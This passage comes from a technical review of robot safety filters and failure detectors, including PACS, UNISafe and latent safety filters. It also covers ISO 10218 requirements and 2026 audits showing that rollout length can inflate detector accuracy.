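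Backing up helped in the simulations by Hung and colleagues but rescued few rollouts in the kitchen experiments by Wong and colleagues. Backing up moves the arm but does not undo what the arm has done, so a dropped peg remains on the floor.

Swerving takes the arm into positions that the policy may never have encountered in training. To avoid this, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes PACS, a filter that keeps the robot on its planned path and changes only its speed. PACS turns each action chunk into a smooth path through the same points, then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the robot could continue for one more step and still stop safely. The check covers every position that the robot and nearby objects could reach in that time. If it fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed.

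The filter follows two rules from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. One requires the robot to stop before any contact. The other permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below the thresholds for pain and injury. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the robot's speed reduces its energy to a quarter.

In simulation, a ball moved across the table while the robot did three tasks. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts without protection, but in only 4% with a common type of filter that steered the arm away from the ball. PACS succeeded in 69% under the no-contact rule and 72% under the energy rule. A second unprotected version, apparently PACS's path planner with the safety checks switched off, succeeded in 70%, so most of PACS's drop from 91% seems to come from the change of controller and not from braking.

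PACS doesn't use a learned uncertainty score. Its guarantee depends on measured positions of people and objects, and on known limits on their speed and on the measurement errors. PACS also needs a policy that tolerates interruptions, so Römer and colleagues gave their policy no explicit information about speed. That way, halting the robot doesn't in itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

All these responses assume that slowing down or stopping makes the situation safer. But an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, and a pan left on a hotplate keeps heating up. In such cases, the robot needs another controller that can choose a safer action.

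### A learned value for safety

The latent safety filters of Nakamura and colleagues learn when to override the robot and what to do instead. They use a world model to predict how each action would change the latent representation z. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ learns from these labels to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures.

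The safety value V looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

If the world model's predictions are random, V(next z) is an average. V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it makes the best possible choices from now on. Suppose the bag is upright and ℓ is 0.6. If slowing down leads to a state with value 0.2 and pulling harder leads to −0.5, V is 0.2, so the robot can still avoid a spill. After one hard pull, ℓ may still be 0.4 because nothing has fallen out yet, but if every action now leads to −0.5, V is −0.5. TAIL-Safe's Q also estimates the lowest margin still to come, but it is trained on recorded attempts by the policy instead of on the best possible actions.

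Nakamura and colleagues can't compute V exactly for latent states with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. A controller learns to keep V high by practising inside the world model, which requires no further real spills. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action one step ahead. If V for the predicted state is above a small limit ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the learned safety controller takes over.

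The first test of the method used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem whose exact solution is known. The safety controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible. A version with access to the car's true state avoided it from 246.

In the simulation with the two blocks, the robot had to lift a third block from between them. It knocked something over in 36% of 50 rollouts without the filter and in 20% with it. It succeeded in all the other rollouts.

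For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a Franka arm, including 150 spills, and labelled the failures by hand. The filter ran 15 times a second, so an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel about three centimetres between checks. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked an attempt to yank the bag up by its closed end but allowed them to lift it by its open end.

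They also trained a deliberately poor diffusion policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which people could lift by the wrong end without spilling. When the bag was open, the filter reduced rollouts with a spill by 63.6%. Over 15 rollouts each, this matches a drop from 11 to 4, though 4 spills in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. Most of the remaining spills were small, at less than 5% of the bag. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which lost only one Skittle in 15 rollouts with or without it.

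The value's accuracy depends on the world model. In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained no right turns, so the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error made the filter overly cautious, but other errors in the world model can be dangerous.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make a dangerous error. Their model was trained without data of a car entering a forbidden area. When it predicted what would happen there, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

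UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, measures uncertainty about the step from one latent state to the next, because the predicted state itself looks normal and checking it for anomalies doesn't reveal the problem. Several small networks each predict the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. UNISafe uses Rényi entropy of order 2, which can be calculated exactly for these distributions.

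With two networks and a single latent number, three cases show what u measures:

- Both networks predict a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They agree that the outcome is variable, so u is 0.
- The means are 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions overlap heavily, and u is 0.12.
- The means are 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The networks are confident and contradict each other, so u is 0.69, the highest possible value for two networks.

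The variance between the means is the same in the last two cases. Subtracting the individual entropies removes much of the aleatoric uncertainty. A robot shouldn't avoid an action merely because its outcome varies.

The threshold ε comes from held-out familiar runs, meaning runs of the same kind as the training data. The computer takes a high quantile of the uncertainty u within each run, then applies the conformal rank rule to these quantiles. If both error levels are 5%, then with probability at least 95%, at least 95% of the steps in another familiar run will have uncertainty below ε. Like other thresholds set from familiar runs, ε doesn't limit missed dangers.

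UNISafe then adds u to the state that the robot has to keep safe. The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the method stays the same, so V also falls when the robot is heading for a state from which it can't avoid uncertain predictions. An ordinary novelty alarm goes off only when the robot is already in unfamiliar territory, whereas UNISafe tries to turn away earlier.

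On the simulated car, with a forbidden area absent from the training data, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Calibration matters, because raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognized to 43%. In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top block, across 1,000 starting positions.

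| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with entropy difference | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe as having the lowest failure rate, but the variance-based version failed slightly less often because it left 28% of attempts unfinished. The entropy version is the better compromise, although it still failed in a fifth of attempts and overrode more than a third of the actions.

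Seo and colleagues tested the UNISafe filter on a real Franka arm, with the task of removing a block from a Jenga tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 720 runs, including 90 failures. A person steering the arm could tilt and pull blocks freely, but UNISafe corrected erratic movements that threatened the tower. When the researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the older filter.

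UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears during the task. A hand reaching for the tower falls outside these assumptions. Seo and colleagues guarantee only the threshold for unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the whole system. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls latent safety filters indispensable practical safeguards even without strict guarantees, but warns that their abrupt changes of control can disrupt the task.

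*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious the safety filter is while the robot works. It compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. Larger errors widen the range of states that the filter treats as possible, and the filter then uses the lowest safety value in that range. The correction depends on an observable error, so it can't help with dangers the sensors don't register.

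### Hazards the camera cannot see

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such dangers on a Franka arm. In one experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The unfiltered policy kept the pan still. A filter with a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but one with only an ordinary colour camera failed to lift it in 17.

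The colour filter generally took over well before the wax overheated. Its main problem was that its safety controller then left the pan on the hotplate, because the world model had not learned that lifting the pan would cool the wax. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the thermal images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its timing was still poor because the colour images contained little information about when to intervene. It took over earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera.

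In the other experiment, an opaque bottle was either empty or full of rice, and the robot had to avoid spilling. A colour camera can detect rice on the plate but not inside the bottle. In more than half of 50 spills, the colour-based world model had estimated the risk at below 20% just before the spill. This happened only once with a touch sensor on the gripper.

Kim and colleagues then used the 50 spills to set thresholds that should let about 12% of dangerous pours through. With either filter, the robot spilled from 7 of 50 full bottles, or 14%, close to the target. With empty bottles, which were safe to tilt, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours. The colour-only filter allowed 9, because it could not meet the target without refusing most harmless pours too.

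In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify how many safe cases a filter must refuse in order to avoid unsafe ones. They divide latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe cases, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of them to avoid the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of safe cases in these mixed cells. If 40 of 100 safe cases are in mixed cells, the filter must refuse at least those 40 to accept no unsafe case in the data.

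A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but no classifier can separate two cases with identical latent states and actions. In a visual navigation test, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had less overlap than the world model's own encoder, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model discards, but not rice that the camera never recorded.

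### What the industrial standard asks for

Factories already protect people from robots with emergency stops and other safety functions that don't use learned scores. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, is the first major revision since 2011 and makes the requirements for such functions more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The topics listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* include risk assessment, protective stops, how reliably safety functions must perform, and how the system must detect their failures.

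The older rules required one reliability grade, performance level d, for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, a company that covers machine safety, the new edition largely drops this rule, and an annex to the edition's second part now lists almost all conceivable safety functions and assigns a level to each.

Performance level d, defined in a related standard, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot got into a dangerous situation once every 100 hours and its monitor had the 4.4% miss rate of the surgical detector with the wrist camera, the monitor would miss one about every 2,300 hours, more than 400 times as often as level d allows. The comparison is rough because the standard's figure covers faults in the safety system, not classification errors. Still, tests with a few hundred rollouts are far too small to show that a monitor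 is this reliable.

In the surgical tests, logpZO caught only 1 of 10 faults with the wrist camera in which the camera kept sending the same image. The detector built by Huang and colleagues caught 9, after an average of 1.7 seconds. They suggest that a simple dedicated check may be enough for this kind of fault, and it would probably be faster.

ISO 10218 applies only to industrial robots. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) lists medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots among the exclusions, so the standard would not cover the surgical robot or a robot in a home kitchen. ANSI adds that designers can still apply the standard's safety principles to other robots. The studies described here took place in simulators and research settings, and they don't show how many companies use learned monitors commercially or how well the monitors work in commercial use.

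For a factory robot, a filter such as PACS is easier to assess than a learned score because an engineer can check its assumptions about speeds, braking and measurement errors one by one. A learned monitor could run alongside the filter to detect dropped pegs and spilled bags, and the filter would still protect people if the monitor missed something.

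## Audits of what failure detectors measure, 2026

In many of the tests described so far, a rollout ended as soon as the robot succeeded but ran to the time limit if it failed. Failed rollouts were therefore longer, and that difference alone can make a detector look accurate.

Suppose every successful peg insertion takes 20 steps and every failed attempt runs to a limit of 100. An alarm that always sounds at step 21 catches every failure and never interrupts a success, without using a camera or any information from the policy. Even a random score does fairly well. If it has a 1% chance of exceeding its threshold at each step, it flags 18% of the successes and 63% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73. If all rollouts were the same length, its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

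Römer and colleagues had already raised this objection to running totals such as Sentinel's. The highest score in a rollout also tends to increase with the number of steps. In late 2026, three studies measured how much rollout length matters.

### A clock in place of the detector

In *EgoOddball*, Li and colleagues took rollouts released with several detectors and replaced each detector's score with the number of steps elapsed. They left the calibration rollouts, sliding windows, thresholds and alarm rules unchanged. For FIPER, which raises an alarm when novelty and action entropy are both high, they first reproduced the published results to within 0.05 on all five tasks.

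The table below also reports time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for earlier alarms. An alarm 30% of the way through a failed rollout gets 0.7, one at 90% gets 0.1, and a missed failure gets 0. The score is the average of the mean credit per failure and the share of successful rollouts with no alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
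|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Push-T | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a pretzel (real) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock equalled or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on Push-T, where every failed rollout ran to the time limit. Most of that gap came from false alarms. Both methods caught nearly all failures, but the clock flagged 6% of successes and FIPER flagged 56%. However, FIPER did not just detect rollouts that ran long, since at one typical threshold setting about four-fifths of its alarms in failed Push-T rollouts came before the step by which 95% of the calibration successes had ended.

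On the stacking task, the clock never raised an alarm. It does so only when a rollout runs longer than every successful calibration rollout, and apparently no test rollout did.

FIPER had higher time-weighted accuracy than the clock on all five tasks, clearly so on stacking and pretzel folding. Li and colleagues had named this in advance as a possible result in FIPER's favour. However, FIPER's scores on sorting and Push-T are not far above the 0.5 that a monitor would get if it never raised an alarm.

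They repeated the test with Sentinel, whose main score, STAC, adds up the disagreement between successive predictions. In ten simulated Push-T settings, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 for the clock and from 0.57 to 1.00 for the STAC variants. On the real chair-pushing task, every success ended within 24 steps and every failure lasted at least 40. The clock scored 0.90, STAC 0.75 to 0.85, and the vision-language model GPT-4o 0.95, but 20 rollouts are too few to show that GPT-4o was better than the clock.

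### The most that length can earn

When an alarm goes off after a fixed number of steps and that number is badly chosen, as on the stacking task, its accuracy understates how well rollout length predicts failure. Li and colleagues therefore derived the highest balanced accuracy that any alarm based only on the step count can reach.

An alarm at step τ flags exactly the rollouts that last longer than τ. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successes that have ended by then, and F_F(τ) the share of failures that have ended. The alarm leaves a share F_S(τ) of successes unflagged and catches a share 1 − F_F(τ) of failures, so its balanced accuracy is

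½ · (1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)).

The ceiling is (1 + D)/2, where D is the largest value of F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) at any step.

For example, suppose nine of ten successes have ended by step 60, but only two of ten failures have. An alarm at step 60 leaves those nine successes unflagged and catches the other eight failures. If no other step gives a larger gap, D is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.85.

The calculation needs only the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts, so an engineer can do it before running any detector. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 released data sets from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. In the other four, most successes also ran to the time limit. In one of SAFE's real-robot sets, every rollout lasted 50 steps, so the ceiling was 0.50. The 25 sets are not independent, since 14 are versions of Push-T.

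A high ceiling means that length could account for much of a detector's score, but it doesn't prove that the detector relies on length. Time-weighted accuracy has a ceiling too. A clock with its alarm step chosen in hindsight could reach 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on Push-T, slightly above FIPER on both.

### Comparing rollouts that are still running

To remove the effect of rollout length, Li and colleagues looked only at rollouts still running at fixed times, such as a quarter of the task's maximum length, and checked whether the detector had already raised an alarm. A detector that uses only elapsed time gives the same result for all of these rollouts, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

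At the quarter mark, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting, 0.601 on stacking, 0.533 on Push-T and 0.669 on pretzel folding. Only the sorting and stacking results were clearly better than chance, and FIPER's novelty score alone did at least as well on both. On Push-T, FIPER was no better than chance at the quarter, half or three-quarter mark. Too few successful chair rollouts were still running for a comparison.

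These scores are lower partly because detecting failure early is harder. A quarter of the way through, the mistake that ruins a rollout may not have happened yet, and a detector scored at that point gets no credit for an alarm at the halfway point. Scoring at later marks has a different drawback, because the only successful rollouts still running are slow ones. On the sorting task, 255 successful rollouts were still running at the quarter mark but only 26 at the three-quarter mark.

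### Changing only the stopping rule

The released data can't show what the same rollouts would have scored under another stopping rule, so Li and colleagues collected 816 new simulated rollouts of a pretrained policy, GR00T N1.7, on four tasks. They ran every rollout to a fixed limit, even after a success, and recorded when the robot first succeeded. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 with all rollouts at full length and 0.965 when the researchers cut the successful ones at the moment of success. They had specified this test in advance, but they point out that the result is almost guaranteed whenever successes come well before the limit.

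A further experiment measured how much camera images add to outcome predictions made at the quarter mark. One model used the task, the time, the robot's joint and gripper positions, and its past actions. A second model also used a visual novelty score, which is the distance from the current image's features to the five nearest sets of features from successful rollouts.

The first attempt, with 416 new rollouts, failed the researchers' own rules because one task had only four successful rollouts still running, below the minimum of five. The second used 1,248 rollouts of a carrot task and a spoon task. Adding the novelty score raised AUROC from 0.7717 to 0.7752. The gain of 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062) was statistically distinguishable from zero but far below the 0.02 that the researchers had set as practically useful. On the carrot task, the novelty score made the prediction slightly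 worse.

Cameras may still be useful for monitoring despite that result, because the test covered only one simple novelty score and the robot's past actions already depend on camera input. In a small check on the 20 real chair rollouts, a similar score reached an AUROC of 0.94 over an opening stretch that every rollout included, so differences in rollout length can't explain it. But covering a quarter of each image with a black square raised the average novelty thirteenfold and lowered the AUROC to 0.33.

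### Step counts on LIBERO-Spatial

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found the same artefact while studying how VLAs respond to reworded instructions. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 500 times on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 predictions and failed ones 28. The number of predictions alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

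The researchers then computed four scores that need no failure labels. Three measured how much the predicted actions changed when they reworded the instruction, altered the image or added noise to the network's internal activity. The fourth measured how consistent successive predictions were. The table gives the AUROC of each score over whole rollouts and over the first five predictions, which every rollout includes.

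| Score | Whole rollout | First five predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Consistency between predictions | 1.000 | 0.629 |

None of the early results is distinguishable from chance. But only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so the test could easily have missed a moderate signal.

A harder version of the tasks, with an extra mug in the scene, produced 51 failures in 500 rollouts. This time Li, Tan and colleagues compared only rollouts that were still running. The rewording score reached an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62 over the first seven predictions, while the other scores stayed at chance until around the eighth. By about the twelfth, the noise and consistency scores had reached 0.70 to 0.79. These two scores contain information about failure beyond elapsed time, but it is much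 weaker than an AUROC of 1.000 suggests, and it appears when the typical successful rollout is nearly over.

### Elapsed time is legitimate evidence

A robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably failing, and Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing is wrong with a monitor that uses elapsed time. They object to crediting vision or policy uncertainty with accuracy that a timer could provide.

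A timer also has limits that don't show up in these tests. It has to be set using the task's normal duration, which is a problem when a VLA is given a new instruction. It also needs a signal that the task is finished. The simulator supplied that signal by ending the rollout. Without one, a robot's timer would have the same problem as in the full-length GR00T rollouts, where it scored 0.500. A timer set to the normal duration also can't warn of a collision in the first second.

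In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) compared a timer with other detectors by the negative consequences of their alarms. They tested two VLAs in simulation, and all 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit, so a count of action chunks again had an AUROC of 1.000. Another detector measured the time since the gripper had last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 over their early part.

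In this comparison, the robot is assumed to reset and start again after every alarm, and each reset counts as much as ten typical successful attempts. On OpenVLA-OFT with altered scenes, the gripper detector added the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task compared with never intervening. A timer that stopped the robot at step 168 added 0.0038, which is indistinguishable from zero. The timer was therefore the better stopping rule, although neither improved on never intervening.

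Both results follow from how much time false alarms waste. A failed attempt wasted about 0.23 times the length of a reset, whereas an unnecessary reset wasted more than the full length of one. Under these assumptions, even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would lose time overall if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of successful rollouts, depending on the policy. FIPER flagged an average of 35% of successful rollouts in its own tests. The calculation counts only lost time, so many more false alarms may be acceptable if a failure can break a glass or injure someone.

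Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also restarted failed rollouts from saved moments to find out when the robot could still have succeeded. Only 14 of 66 failures had any moment from which simply continuing would probably have worked. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and backed away, raised this number to 34. A detector can therefore separate failures from successes very well even when no available response would prevent the failure.

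Some measures are meant to credit a detector only for the time its alarm saves. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) treats a missed failure as detected at the time limit, so a detector gains only by raising an alarm before then. This helps, but in tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, an alarm set to go off at a fixed step still passed on this measure in three of four test sets.

### Cutting rollouts to equal length

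*SAFE* handles the artefact by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of that task's shortest one before computing AUROC. Li, Fan and colleagues found that, on the released LIBERO-10 rollouts of π0-FAST, this lowered the AUROC of a score based on the policy's least probable action token from 0.88 to 0.63. The AUROC of the highest token entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.54.

Cutting all rollouts to the length of the shortest one discards most of the evidence. On four of FIPER's five tasks, the shortest rollout covers 16–24% of the maximum length. On the sorting task, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.538 over this opening but 0.634 among rollouts still running at the halfway mark.

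Differences between tasks can also inflate AUROC when researchers pool several tasks. Suppose two tasks have equally many rollouts, and one fails 90% of the time and the other 10%. A detector that scores every rollout of the first task above every rollout of the second, with the same score within each task, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 without using anything that happens during a rollout. On LIBERO-10, Li, Fan and colleagues got 0.843 by predicting each rollout's outcome from its task's failure rate in other rollouts. The clock still scored above chance after cutting, at 0.587, because the cut-off length differed between tasks.

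A detector has no failure rates for new tasks, so it can't make this exact prediction. But it may learn to recognise difficult tasks, which would fit the earlier finding that SAFE flagged 40% of failures in one test after the first step. SAFE's real-robot test avoided the problem by using equal numbers of successes and failures for each task. In that test, SAFE's small network did worse on new tasks than in any of the simulated tests.

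### Settings chosen on the test data

A second reason FIPER's results are optimistic is that Römer and colleagues used the test rollouts to choose the window lengths and the type of threshold. The best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new rollouts.

Li, Fan and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the test rollouts in half, choosing the settings on one half and testing them on the other, then swapping the halves. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average, roughly a quarter of its lead over a monitor that never raises an alarm. On pretzel folding, which has only 20 test rollouts, it fell by 0.153. Balanced accuracy hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from choosing settings with half as many rollouts, which makes a poor choice more likely.

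FAIL-Detect's best-score averages probably have a similar bias. Its developers released code but no rollouts, so the audit couldn't measure it.

### Which earlier results are affected

The audits apply most directly to FIPER's balanced accuracies on all five tasks and Sentinel's on Push-T and chair pushing. They also cast some doubt on rankings of detectors. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock on the sorting task, first over full rollouts and then a quarter of the way through, and 14 of the 15 pairs changed order. When the clock was excluded, there were too few data to establish that the ranking reversed.

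They did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors, and the released data they used did not include Sentinel's box-closing rollouts. None of the three studies tested the 2026 flow-matching scores, velocity-field disagreement and accel. In accel's simulated tests, 26–55% of failures lasted longer than the longest successful calibration rollout, so a timer set to that rollout's length would have caught at least that many. Comparing accel with a timer would show how much of its 69% average detection rate comes from the policy's behaviour rather than elapsed time.

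A timer is less likely to score well on the early-warning test by Podolinsky and colleagues, because alarms after the onset of failure don't count. It could still earn some credit when the failure starts late. In their LIBERO-X tests, the robot got stuck or made no progress in 14% of failures, and these failures started at 15.5 seconds on average.

ILeSiA replays a path of fixed duration, so its failed runs are not systematically longer than its successful ones. Even where failed runs are longer, conformal bounds on false alarms still hold, because they concern only successful runs.
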